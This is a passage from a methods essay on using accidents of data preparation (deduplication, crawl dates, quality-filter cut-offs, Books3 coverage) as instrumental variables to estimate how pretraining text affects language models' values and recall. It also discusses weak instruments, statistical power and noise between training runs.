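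The scope of deduplication matters as much as the threshold. Penedo and colleagues had 4 trillion tokens left after removing near-copies across all 96 snapshots, but 20 trillion after removing them only within each snapshot. When they trained models on equal samples from the two corpora, the smaller corpus gave results little better than no deduplication, while the larger one matched RefinedWeb. The pass across all snapshots began with the newest, so the text that survived from the oldest ones was mostly absent from later snapshots. Penedo and colleagues suggest that deduplication helps mostly by removing very large clusters of near-copies, some with hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

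Corpus size also affects how often training repeats each document. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would include the average document 0.75 times if it drew on the corpus of 20 trillion, and 3.75 times if it drew on the corpus of 4 trillion. Stricter deduplication thus lowers exposure to widely copied texts and raises exposure to all the others, which violates monotonicity.

Repetition also affects the model directly. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens of heavily filtered text. A model trained only on new text averaged 0.550 across 22 tasks, while one trained for ten passes over a tenth as much text averaged 0.489. Doubling the weight decay, which holds the model's parameters closer to zero, raised the second score to 0.523. With such adjustments, ten passes over the filtered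 text even beat a single pass over a corpus ten times larger that included it. The size and even the sign of the direct effect therefore depend on other parts of the training recipe.

Fang and colleagues also found that often-copied documents tend to be better. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on different selections of 138 billion tokens from one corpus. Deduplicating everything before sampling gave a score of 41.7. Keeping only documents with at least seven duplicates, and one copy of each, gave 45.8, even though this discards over 96% of the documents. The number of copies is therefore a sign of quality, so a rule that acts on copies also affects the quality of the training data.

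### Crawl dates

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot every month or two. A page that goes online the day before the crawler's visit can enter the corpus, but one that goes online the day after can't be captured until the next visit. FineWeb includes the web address, snapshot and crawl date of every document, so anyone can trace which pages a given visit captured.

Over a few days, the timing of a crawler's visit probably has little to do with what an article says. A researcher could therefore compare articles that a site published just before the visit with those it published just after. However, the next snapshot can capture most pages that the visit missed, so the first stage is large only for the last snapshot before the corpus closes, or for pages that change or disappear between visits. The crawler also doesn't choose pages at random, and Ardalani and colleagues note that Common Crawl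 favours well-connected pages. If an election falls between the two groups of articles, they will differ in content as well as exposure.

Comparing whole snapshots is much riskier. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, trained two models on each of the 96 snapshots. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens drawn at random from its snapshot. The researchers averaged the last three saved versions of both models, and some snapshots still came out far worse than others. They looked for changes in the most common web addresses and for leaked test questions, but found no conclusive explanation. This weakens the crawl date as an instrument, because the date clearly affects the model through something other than the subject a researcher wants to study, and nobody can adjust for it without knowing what it is.

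Crawl date could also affect a model's values through AI-generated text. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until an early 2023 snapshot, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The count is a rough proxy, since people use these phrases too and much AI-generated text contains none of them. But this route matters more than most for research on values, because a model trained on later snapshots may sound like an AI assistant simply because those snapshots contain AI assistants' output. If a researcher used crawl date as an instrument for exposure to news about AI, the ratio would include the effect of the chatbot text as well as that of the news.

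### Publishers who opt out

The set of sites that crawlers may visit has also changed. Site owners can block crawlers with a robots.txt file, and many began blocking AI companies in mid-2023. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb restricted to educational text, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose.

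An opt-out date changes exposure to one publisher, because Common Crawl keeps the text it collected before a block and collects none afterward. The date is a flawed instrument, though, because publishers choose when to block and many did so in the same period. It therefore also coincides with a general shift in the crawl away from large news and science sites.

The first stage is also weaker than one would expect from a list of blocked sites. Fan and colleagues counted documents that share a run of 50 tokens with text from the *New York Times* website. The share of such documents fell by only a quarter, from 0.354% of the original corpus to 0.267% of the filtered one, because other sites had republished the articles. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the share fell by about a third.

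To test the filter's effect, Fan and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. Average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, scored 42.6. The models did differ in knowledge from tables and lists and in resistance to deliberately misleading statements. With one model per version, small differences may be chance, and none of the tests measured values. The similar averages are therefore weak support for exclusion. Replacing newspapers with personal blogs could change which opinions a model tends to express without reducing its general knowledge.

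### Calendar time across models

A researcher might also use a model's cutoff, the date its training data ends, and compare models with cutoffs before and after some change in the web. This reintroduces the confounder König and colleagues warn about, calendar time, because architectures and benchmark tuning have changed over the same years. Post-training has changed too, which matters especially for values.

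König and colleagues discuss one attempt to remove the effect of benchmark tuning, in which researchers fine-tuned older and newer models on the same relevant data before testing them, so that all were prepared for the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result then shows how well each model adapts to the test rather than what its pretraining did. Similarly, if a researcher studying values gave every model the same post-training to cancel out differences between developers, the comparison would measure how the pretrained models respond to that post-training, which may be worth knowing but is a different effect.

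Adding more models can't solve the problem as long as their designs change along with their cutoffs. Solving it would require models with the same design but different cutoffs, and a developer who trained those would be running an experiment.

### Just above and just below a filter's cut-off

Filtering rules offer a more precise comparison. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual kind of quality filter. Developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from a large set of ordinary ones, score the whole corpus with it, and keep the top fraction. Documents just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same, unlike those at opposite ends of the ranking, but only the ones above it enter the training data.

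Comparing such documents is called a regression discontinuity design. The researcher fits one line or curve to the outcomes just below the cut-off and another to those just above it, then measures the gap between the two at the cut-off. The key assumption is that everything else changes smoothly with the score. This often fails in studies of people because they know the rule and act to get a score above the cut-off, as when a student argues for one more mark. Web authors usually couldn't have known how a classifier built later would score them.

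To use a filter's cut-off as an instrument, a researcher needs to identify the pages that barely passed or barely failed, which is possible with FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. They rounded the classifier's scores to whole numbers and kept pages with a 3 or more, so the cut-off was an unrounded score of 2.5. According to Hugging Face, this removed 92% of the corpus. The classifier is public, so anyone can recompute the unrounded scores and find the pages near the cut-off.

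Passing the filter usually changes exposure by less than one full copy, however. A page that fails may survive on another site, where a slightly different layout earns it a slightly higher score. A page that passes may have extra copies. The design is then called fuzzy, and its estimate is a Wald ratio:

( Y₊ − Y₋ ) / ( S₊ − S₋ )

Here Y₊ and Y₋ are the average outcomes just above and just below the cut-off, and S₊ and S₋ are the average numbers of copies. In an invented example, pages just above the cut-off have 1.2 copies on average and pages just below have 0.6, and the model's stance scores on their topics are 0.29 and 0.26. The effect is 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05 per copy. A researcher who assumed that failing pages never appear and passing pages appear once would divide by 1 and report 0.03.

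Rules based on simple counts need more care. One of FineWeb's filters removes pages on which at most 12% of lines end with punctuation. It keeps a page with one such line out of eight (12.5%) but removes a page with one out of nine (11.1%). Pages just above and below the cut-off can therefore differ in length, which violates the assumption of smooth change. This matters less for long pages, because their possible percentages are closer together.

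Some filtering rules look arbitrary even though they don't use a score. As Penedo and colleagues recount, the makers of C4, an older corpus, dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, a rule that alone removes 2.8% of tokens in a similar corpus. The rule was meant to exclude computer code, but it would also remove an essay with one stray bracket from a faulty page template. Which essays have a stray bracket might be close to random within a site, but not across sites, since technology blogs contain more brackets than cookery blogs.

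Other developers have replaced the cut-off with random sampling. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists ten filters from earlier work, and several of them, including those behind GPT-3 and The Pile, sample documents based on their scores. If such a filter draws at random, then among documents with the same score, chance alone determines which ones it keeps. This randomness covers a wide range of scores instead of a single point, so it is a better instrument than a cut-off. To use it, a researcher needs the scores and a record of the documents the filter removed.

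An estimate based on a cut-off applies only to documents near it. For FineWeb-Edu, those are pages of middling educational value, and an effect measured on them may not hold for textbooks or conspiracy forums. The design also needs a separate outcome for each document or topic, which a general disposition does not have. König and colleagues point to a study that used a similar cut-off in a tokeniser's vocabulary, where each word has its own outcome.

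### What else a filter changes

To study a general disposition, a researcher would have to compare models trained with different filters, which brings in all the side effects of filtering. The filter settings are also no longer arbitrary. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, compares several ways of setting the filters' cut-offs by training models on the filtered data. Penedo and colleagues likewise chose 3 as the cut-off for FineWeb-Edu because it gave the best trade-off between test scores. This isn't a problem when comparing documents on either side of one cut-off, but when comparing models with different cut-offs, it means that developers chose the instrument for its effect on the model.

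Filters differ widely in how much data they remove. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied several to the same pool of web text. An English-language filter left 28.2% of the data, a repetition filter left 45.3%, and another filter left only 2.1%. Filtering therefore has the same repetition problem as deduplication, often to a greater degree.

Filters remove a non-random sample of the web. Lucy and colleagues used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to learn who had made them, then applied the filters to another page from each site. A widely used set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. Among sites made by individuals, it removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% by counsellors. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Lucy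 and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers in effect filter by topic, and that tools for recognising English can miss English text from some parts of the world.

Filters against toxic language may also remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, as Frauen and colleagues note. An educational filter can have a similar effect. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, on tweets in African American English. Perplexity was 247 for a model trained on FineWeb and 575 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. For tweets from a comparison group of white users, it rose from 99 to 192. The educational filter made the model worse at predicting both groups of tweets, but the effect was somewhat larger for African American English. The filter also raised the share of text about education and history and lowered the shares of business, entertainment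 and travel.

These shifts can themselves affect the model. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted web text by register, or kind of text, such as news, instructions or opinion. They trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register for up to 100 billion tokens. The model trained on instructions was good at questions about physical objects but barely better than guessing at questions about the world. Training on stories and blogs helped with questions about social situations. The model trained on opinion pieces ranked fourth overall, and the one trained on news did surprisingly badly. These tests measure ability, but if register has a comparable effect on values, then a filter that removes opinion pieces changes a model's values through tone and form as well as through the views those pieces express.

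Suppose a researcher wants to know how text about AI affects a model's willingness to accept correction, and uses a toxicity filter as the instrument because it removes many angry forum threads about AI. The first stage, the filter's effect on the amount of text about AI, may be large. But the filter also removes angry threads about other subjects, and training on fewer arguments might itself make a model more agreeable. A blocklist of words about AI is more selective, but it is a deliberate treatment rather than an accidental one, and it still changes the rest of the training data because other text replaces the removed documents.

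The sign of a filter's direct effect is hard to guess, and a researcher who has to assume one can find studies to support either. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filters improved performance even though they removed data, while toxicity filters made models worse at answering questions in most subjects. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by contrast, a one-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss when trained on the unfiltered pool.

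### Checking for other paths

Several tests can expose a violation of exclusion, though none can prove that it holds. One is to check a placebo outcome, which the exposure shouldn't affect. If a deduplication threshold is supposed to change a model's politics only through political text, it shouldn't change the model's arithmetic. The results on thresholds and compute suggest it would. A change in arithmetic reveals an effect on general ability, but a stable score doesn't rule out other paths, such as a change in tone. The best placebo outcomes are ones that the suspected path would also affect. If the worry is that a filter makes a model more agreeable, testing agreeableness on subjects unrelated to the filtered text is more informative than testing arithmetic.

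For comparisons between documents, the researcher can also test a placebo model that never trained on the corpus. If its answers jump at the filter's cut-off, the documents on the two sides already differed before filtering. This test can detect a failure of independence but is of little use for checking exclusion. The researcher can run a similar check at a placebo cut-off, such as an unrounded score of 2.2, where FineWeb-Edu's filter changes nothing and neither the exposure nor the outcome should jump.

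As a further check, the researcher can repeat the analysis with 1,000 hash seeds that nobody used in training, holding the model's answers fixed. If the unused seeds almost never give a relationship as strong as the real seed does, chance is a poor explanation. The check is valid even if training on one text changes the answers about another, because it tests the hypothesis that the seed changed no answers at all. It can show that the seed had an effect, but not that the effect came through the number of copies.

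Two instruments for the same exposure provide another test. Let πᵢ be the first stage of instrument i and δᵢ its direct effect on the outcome. If each copy has the same effect β, the Wald ratio for that instrument is

β + δᵢ / πᵢ

If two instruments' ratios differ by more than sampling error, either at least one instrument is invalid, or the effect of a copy varies and the instruments act on different texts. For example, chance in the hashing mostly affects moderately similar pairs, while chance in the sharding also affects near-identical ones, so their ratios could differ even if both instruments are valid. Invalid instruments can also give the same ratio. If the true effect is 0.025 per copy, a deduplication rule that removes 0.8 copies and has a direct effect of −0.02 gives a ratio of 0.05, and so does a filter change that adds 0.4 copies and has a direct effect of +0.01. Comparing ratios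 detects bias only when the instruments' biases differ, so it works best with instruments that would fail for unrelated reasons, whereas two deduplication thresholds would probably fail in the same way.

The remaining approach is to allow for a small violation and see whether the conclusion survives. Frauen and colleagues recommend such methods, known as sensitivity analysis and partial identification, where the usual assumptions are doubtful. In the earlier invented example, a rule removed 0.8 copies and lowered the stance score by 0.04, for a ratio of 0.05. If the direct effect could be anything from −d to +d, the true effect of a copy lies between

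0.05 − d / 0.8 and 0.05 + d / 0.8

With d = 0.01, the range is 0.0375 to 0.0625. With d = 0.04, it is 0 to 0.10, so we can no longer conclude from the data that copies matter. Sampling error widens both ranges.

The bounds are only as reliable as the reasons for choosing d. The data can sometimes help, because the rule can't change the number of copies in topics whose texts have no near-copies. If stance scores still differ between such topics where the rule ran and those where it didn't, the difference estimates the direct effect. This comparison would detect the effect of a rule that also deletes comment pages, provided it deletes them equally for copied and uncopied texts. It would miss any effect on the whole model, because that effect shifts both groups of topics alike and cancels out. When the instrument is a threshold for the entire corpus, the model has no unaffected topics to compare,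 so d has to come from judgement or retraining.

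## Weak instruments and the shortage of training runs

An instrument can satisfy the exclusion and independence assumptions and still be useless because it hardly changes exposure. Economists call an instrument weak when its first stage, meaning its effect on exposure, is small compared with the sampling noise. Weak instruments are a serious problem for research on values, because accidents of data preparation usually change a subject's share of the corpus only slightly, and a comparison of whole models has few training runs to average over.

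### A small, noisy denominator

The Wald ratio divides a difference in outcomes by a difference in exposure. If the instrument is weak, the estimated difference in exposure may be mostly due to chance. Suppose the true difference is 1 unit and the standard error of its estimate is also 1. An estimate of 0.1 would be unremarkable, and dividing by it instead of by 1 makes the result ten times larger. About one sample in six gives a negative estimate, which reverses the sign of the result.

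Extreme values are so common that the ratio from a single instrument has no mean. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, therefore measure its bias by its median, which is pulled towards the confounded estimate. Suppose models from different companies are compared using an instrument that has no effect on exposure. The two groups will still differ a little in exposure by chance, and the group with more exposure will also tend to have more of whatever usually accompanies exposure, such as a later release date or a certain style of post-training. Its scores will therefore differ from the other group's by about as much as an ordinary regression would predict from the difference in exposure, and the ratio will reproduce the confounding. Bound, Jaeger and Baker drew attention to this bias in *Problems with instrumental variables estimation*. Because of it, agreement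 with an ordinary regression is hard to interpret, since it could mean either that there was little confounding or that the instrument was too weak to remove it.

A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from any direct effect it has on the outcome, as in the earlier example of a rule that removes only 0.1 copies. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which draws on more than 60 replicated studies, warns that this bias can exceed that of an ordinary regression.

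### The first-stage F-statistic

The usual measure of strength is the first-stage F-statistic. For one instrument, it is

F = ( π̂ / SE(π̂) )²

where π̂ is the estimated first stage and SE(π̂) its standard error. F averages about 1 when the instrument does nothing. A rule of thumb from 1997 treats an instrument as strong enough if F exceeds 10. Andrews, Stock and Sun, in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, checked the rule with simulations based on more than 100 published estimates. When F averaged less than 10, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time sometimes gave them more than 30% of the time. Above 10, the problem largely disappeared.

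Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in a draft of *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, found that the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is guaranteed to have 95% coverage however severe the confounding only if F is above 104.7. A researcher who keeps the threshold of 10 has to use 3.43 standard errors instead. The published version (2022) replaces the single threshold with a correction to the standard error that grows smoothly as F falls. For a quarter of the estimates they examined, from 61 economics papers, the correction makes the standard error at least 49% larger.

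Angrist and Kolesár think this worst case is unrealistic. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the parts of exposure and outcome that the instrument doesn't explain. If ρ is below 0.76 in size, a 5% test gives false positives at most 10% of the time, however weak the instrument, because the standard error grows as the instrument weakens. They estimate that ρ never exceeds 0.47 in three well-known studies. Keane and Neal (2024) are more cautious, finding in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* that when F is between 10 and 20, the ordinary regression estimate is often closer to the truth than the instrumental-variables estimate.

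For language models, the size of ρ probably depends on which models are compared. Runs that differ only in the instrument and the training seed have little confounding, so ρ should be small. When the models come from different companies, each company's decisions affect both the corpus and the post-training, so ρ could be much higher than in the economic studies.

Trying many data-preparation settings and keeping those with a large F can produce more false positives, because a setting can have a large F when it happens to correlate with the confounders in those training runs. When Andrews and colleagues discarded simulated samples with an F below 10, the highest false-positive rate rose from under 35% to over 70%.

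### Anderson-Rubin intervals

With a single instrument, a researcher can avoid the argument over thresholds by reporting an Anderson-Rubin interval, which is valid at any strength. It starts from the fact that if each unit of exposure has effect β₀, the reduced form must equal β₀ times the first stage. Write q̂ for the estimated reduced form. The researcher goes through possible values of β₀ and keeps each one for which

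( q̂ − β₀π̂ )² / ( Var(q̂) − 2β₀Cov(q̂, π̂) + β₀²Var(π̂) ) ≤ 3.84

The values that remain form the 95% interval. Nothing here divides by π̂, so a small first stage does no damage.

In an invented example, an instrument raises exposure by 2 units and the score by 4 points, so the Wald ratio is 2. The standard error of the reduced form is 1, and the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. The intervals depend on how precisely the researcher knows the first stage:

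| Standard error of first stage | F | Usual 95% interval | Anderson-Rubin 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.1 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.9 to 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 to 4.2 | 0.8 to about 100 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | −0.4 to 4.4 | below −25 or above 0.7 |

The last row is correct, though it looks absurd. When F is below 3.84, the data are compatible with a first stage of zero, so no finite range can be relied on to contain the true effect. All three Anderson-Rubin intervals exclude zero because testing β₀ = 0 amounts to testing whether the reduced form is zero, and its estimate is four standard errors from zero.

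Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting this interval whatever the value of F. Among 34 published estimates with one instrument, it was infinite for two and on average 56.5% longer than the usual interval for the rest. When F was above 50, the two intervals' lengths differed by only 0.04%, so reporting this one sacrifices almost no precision when the instrument is strong.

### Many weak instruments

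Data preparation has dozens of settings, and a researcher might hope that together they make one strong instrument. In two-stage least squares, they don't. Let K be the number of instruments and C their combined strength (the variation in exposure that they truly explain, divided by the variance of the noise). The bias, as a fraction of the bias in an ordinary regression, is roughly

K / (K + C)

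If one instrument has a strength of 1, twenty like it have a combined strength of 20, and the fraction is one half in both cases. The fraction doesn't fall because each added instrument lets the first stage fit a little more of the confounded noise, which is the overfitting described earlier. The standard error does shrink as instruments are added, so the biased estimate looks precise.

The schooling study described earlier became the standard warning about weak instruments. One version combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth to make 180 instruments. As Angrist and Kolesár recount, Bound and colleagues replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones and got similar estimates and standard errors.

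One remedy is to predict each unit's exposure from a first stage that leaves that unit out. This removes the bias from overfitting, but *Weak Identification with Many Instruments* (Mikusheva and Sun, 2023) shows that the total strength needed still grows with the number of instruments, because C divided by the square root of K has to be large. By this measure, 100 equally informative instruments are ten times as strong as one, while 100 that share the strength of one are a tenth as strong. *Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2020) proves that no method can avoid this requirement without some prior knowledge of how to combine the instruments.

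Mikusheva and Sun applied the remedy to the schooling data, which cover 329,509 men. With 180 instruments, the 95% interval for the return to a year of school was 6.6% to 13.2%. With 1,530 instruments, it widened to between 2.4% and 12.1%. A study of training runs would have far fewer units.

### How many runs a small change needs

The following numbers are invented. A change in the deduplication threshold raises one topic's share of the corpus from 0.100% to 0.103%. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would raise a disposition score by 2 points, and the score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs that differ only in their seed. The expected difference between the two thresholds is

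Δ = 2 × (0.003 / 0.1) = 0.06 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the 5% level, with a standard deviation of σ, a researcher needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

runs per arm, which comes to about 4,400, or 8,800 in total. With ten runs per arm, the 95% interval for the effect of 0.1 percentage points would extend about 29 points either side of the estimate, when the true effect is 2.

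The F-statistic might not reveal this. If the developer counts the topic's share exactly and it barely varies within each arm, F is enormous even though the change is tiny. The estimate is then unbiased but far too noisy to use. Comparing different companies' models also lowers F. If the topic's share varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, F averages about 1 + 0.011n, where n is the number of models in each group. An average F of 10 would take about 800 models per group, and 104.7 would take about 9,200.

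The number of runs needed falls with the square of the change in exposure. A developer who deliberately doubled the topic's share to 0.2% would expect a difference of 2 points and could detect it with five or six runs per arm. A developer with the resources for thousands of runs to study an accidental change in exposure could therefore learn more from a handful of deliberate experiments.

### Noise between training runs

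The standard deviation of 1 point was an assumption. Measurements of other outcomes suggest that noise between seeds can easily hide a modest effect. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested a method that trains a model on artificial bracket languages before ordinary text. An earlier study, based on one run of a one-billion-parameter model, had found that the method saved 33% of training tokens. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained each version with three seeds. For their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, tokeniser and bracket language. All three seeds gave a gain in 20 combinations and a loss in six. In the other 22, some seeds gave a gain and others a loss. These were short runs of about 655 million tokens, and longer ones may be more stable.

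Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage. They trained 32 models with 124 million parameters, each on 2.5 billion tokens, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. In three versions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new sequence contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth version was unaltered. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until the replacement.

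Fifty steps later, models that had trained on one of the two readable passages predicted it better than models that had trained on the other. The advantage was about 0.04 nats per token, or roughly 4% more probability on each correct token, and it appeared with all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it. They would probably have detected an effect of 0.025 nats for the passage about the invented person, but the effect would have had to be 0.079 nats for the passage about the real person. The evidence of fading is therefore much better for the passage about the invented person.

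The altered models' parameters had nevertheless moved far from their twins', by 44% of the typical distance between models with different seeds. The random characters moved them about as far as the readable passages did. To compare how the models functioned, Speck and Shepard averaged the parameters of two models in varying proportions and measured how much worse the blends predicted text. Blending a model with its twin raised the loss by 0.15 nats, while blending models with different seeds raised it by 4.9. So even a large change in parameters is poor evidence that a text had a lasting effect on behaviour.

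At the end of training, the clearest difference in predicting the passages was between unaltered twins and altered models tested on a passage they had never seen. This difference was 0.052 nats, larger than the original learning effect, and Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that all the altered runs shared. A study of a filtering rule could mistake similar drift for the rule's effect if it compared altered runs only with unaltered ones. A better control would alter a similar amount of unrelated text.

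One passage near the start of training is an extreme case. A new threshold changes many documents throughout the run, including some near the end, whose effects have less time to fade. Neither study measured values, so the noise in a disposition score must be estimated separately. PolyPythias, a set of fifty runs mentioned by Speck and Shepard that vary only the seed, would be a natural place to start.

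Using the same seeds in both arms might reduce the noise. If paired scores have a correlation of r, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 would cut it from 4,400 to 440. But pairing the two readable passages by seed gave Speck and Shepard almost no extra precision in their blending test. Each of their runs took 9.8 hours, so 8,800 runs, one after another, would take almost ten years, even for models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019.

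### Hundreds of small runs

Public models can't fill the gap. König and colleagues note that few large ones exist, while a data mixture can have thousands of components.

Studies of data mixtures do train hundreds of models. *CausalMix*, described earlier, fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters 512 times. For each run, Tang and colleagues drew a pool of examples, recorded features such as their difficulty and writing style, and then chose the mixture at random. They used the pool's features to predict the test score and the logarithm of each ingredient's share, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and related the remaining variation in the scores to that in the log shares. Because the mixtures were random, the subtraction only reduces noise. The method also lets an ingredient's effect differ between pools, so extra mathematics, for example, could help with one pool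 and harm with another.

The same design could give precise estimates for values. If each run's share of a topic is random, the standard error of its estimated effect is about

σ / ( SD(share) × √N )

where N is the number of runs. Returning to the invented topic, suppose the researcher draws its share evenly between 0% and 0.2% in 512 runs. The standard error is then about 0.08 points per 0.1 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 2. One set of runs can also serve many topics, provided their shares vary separately. Tang and colleagues varied only five broad ingredients, such as coding and mathematics, so a narrow subject would have to become an ingredient of its own.

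### From small models to large ones

Tang and colleagues used their small runs to choose a data mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model, and report that the mixture performed competitively with those from other methods. That is encouraging for test scores, but one can choose a useful mixture by roughly identifying the best data sources, without accurately estimating each one's effect.

König and colleagues review how well such extrapolation works. In one case, developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. But several studies found that these predictions hold only while the composition of the data stays the same, and a mixture experiment changes that composition. Another study found that small models were no longer reliable for selecting data when other training settings changed.

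Values may carry over from small models to large ones less well than prediction error, which tends to change smoothly with size. A small model's answer may look misaligned because the model misunderstood the scenario, and training on more text about the subject might then change its comprehension rather than its preferences. If a disposition appears only above a certain size, runs on smaller models cannot show what causes it, however many there are.

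Researchers can instead fine-tune a model as large as the one they want to study, but fine-tuning is a different treatment from pretraining. König and colleagues point out that fine-tuning usually repeats its examples several times, whereas a model often forgets text that it saw once, early in pretraining. Fine-tuning studies therefore tend to overestimate how much private text a model would reveal after ordinary pretraining, and they could similarly overestimate a text's effect on the model's values.

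Small runs can't establish that an effect persists at a larger size. Researchers have to repeat at least part of the experiment at that size, and training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size Tice and colleagues used, costs far more than training one with half a billion. A sensible compromise is to use many small runs to find the data with the largest apparent effects, then use the few large runs to test big, deliberate changes to that data.

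## An instrument applied to deployed models: the Books3 study

A researcher with too few training runs can instead study an outcome that differs from text to text within one model. Jia and Nagaraj did this in *Cloze Encounters*, the only known study to use an instrument on the training data of deployed models. They estimated how much better a model recalls a book whose full text is in Books3. The detailed figures here come from a draft they circulated in February 2025. The version that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in May uses the same 12,916 books and has the same main percentages.

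### Guessing a missing name

Shawn Presser compiled the roughly 196,000 books in Books3 from Bibliotik, a library of pirated e-books, to give open projects a collection like the one OpenAI presumably used for GPT-3. Jia and Nagaraj date Books3 to October 2022, but that must be a mistake, because it was already part of The Pile, which came out in 2020. It therefore can't contain books published after that year.

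To build their sample, Jia and Nagaraj found 794,081 books in an online catalogue and matched 518,684 of them to Goodreads, a site where readers review books. They obtained the full texts of 16,161 from LibGen, another pirate library. After losses in processing, 12,916 books remained, and Books3 contains 6,349 of them. The median publication year is 2004, and about 71% of the books with a listed genre are nonfiction.

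The outcome is each book's score on a test called name cloze, which *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) used to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorised. For each book, Jia and Nagaraj sampled up to 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain exactly one name. They hid the name and asked the model to guess it, without mentioning the book's title. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, someone pulls his feet up onto a branch while discussing the emotions of satyrs, and the correct answer is "Grover". A book's score is the share of its passages that the model gets right.

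In the original test, guessing the hidden name was nearly impossible without knowing the book. One of Chang's co-authors tried it and got 0%, and always guessing "Mary" would have scored 0.6%. Jia and Nagaraj cite the human score of 0%, but their version is probably easier because it uses mostly nonfiction and hides places, organisations and vehicles as well as people, whereas Chang and colleagues used only fiction and hid only people's names. A well-informed reader can sometimes work out the added kinds of names, and might guess "London" from a passage about the British parliament.

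The scores fit this suspicion. GPT-3.5 averaged 12% on Jia and Nagaraj's books, many of them obscure. In Chang and colleagues' study, it scored below 3% in eight of ten categories of fiction, including bestsellers and Pulitzer nominees. Lucky or informed guesses don't bias the estimate if they are equally common for all books, but they can if names are easier to guess in books from some years than in books from others.

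### Publication year as the instrument

Comparing books inside and outside Books3 would mix the effect of the full text with that of popularity. Chang and colleagues searched the web for short phrases from each novel and found that GPT-4 did better on novels with more matches. The rank correlation between its performance and the number of Google matches was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. They suspect that popularity explains both the matches and the performance, since a popular book is quoted, reviewed and copied in many places and is more likely to appear in a collection like Books3.

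Jia and Nagaraj's instrument uses the uneven coverage of Books3 over time. Almost 80% of its books came out between 2000 and 2019, and almost 14% in just two years, 2013 and 2014. Coverage falls sharply after 2018. Jia and Nagaraj attribute this pattern to the years in which Bibliotik's members were most active. For a book published in year t, the instrument is

Share(t) = number of Books3 books first published in year t / number of books in Books3

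The first stage is very strong. A one-percentage-point increase in the share is associated with a 7.7-percentage-point increase in the chance that Books3 contains a given book from the sample. The years 2013 and 2014 each account for about 7% of Books3, so a book from either year is about 54 percentage points more likely to be included than a book from a year that Books3 hardly covers. Jia and Nagaraj report an F-statistic of 3,384 in the text and 3,891 in a table, both far above any threshold for a weak instrument.

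They then estimated how inclusion affected the scores of six models. The last column below comes from a separate regression that compares books published from 2011 to 2020 with all other books.

| Model | Average score | Estimated effect of inclusion | Effect relative to average | Gap between books from 2011–2020 and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% | 3.1 points |
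| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% | 2.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% | 3.1 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7% | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% | 3.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | none detected | 1.1 points |

The largest effect, for GPT-3.5, is 2.8 percentage points, or fewer than three extra names per 100 passages. It is a local average treatment effect, so it applies to books that are in Books3 because of when they came out, not to famous books that pirates would have copied in any year. The instrument itself makes a smaller difference. Inclusion differs by 54 points between the best-covered and worst-covered years, and multiplying that by the 2.8-point effect gives a difference of about 1.5 points.

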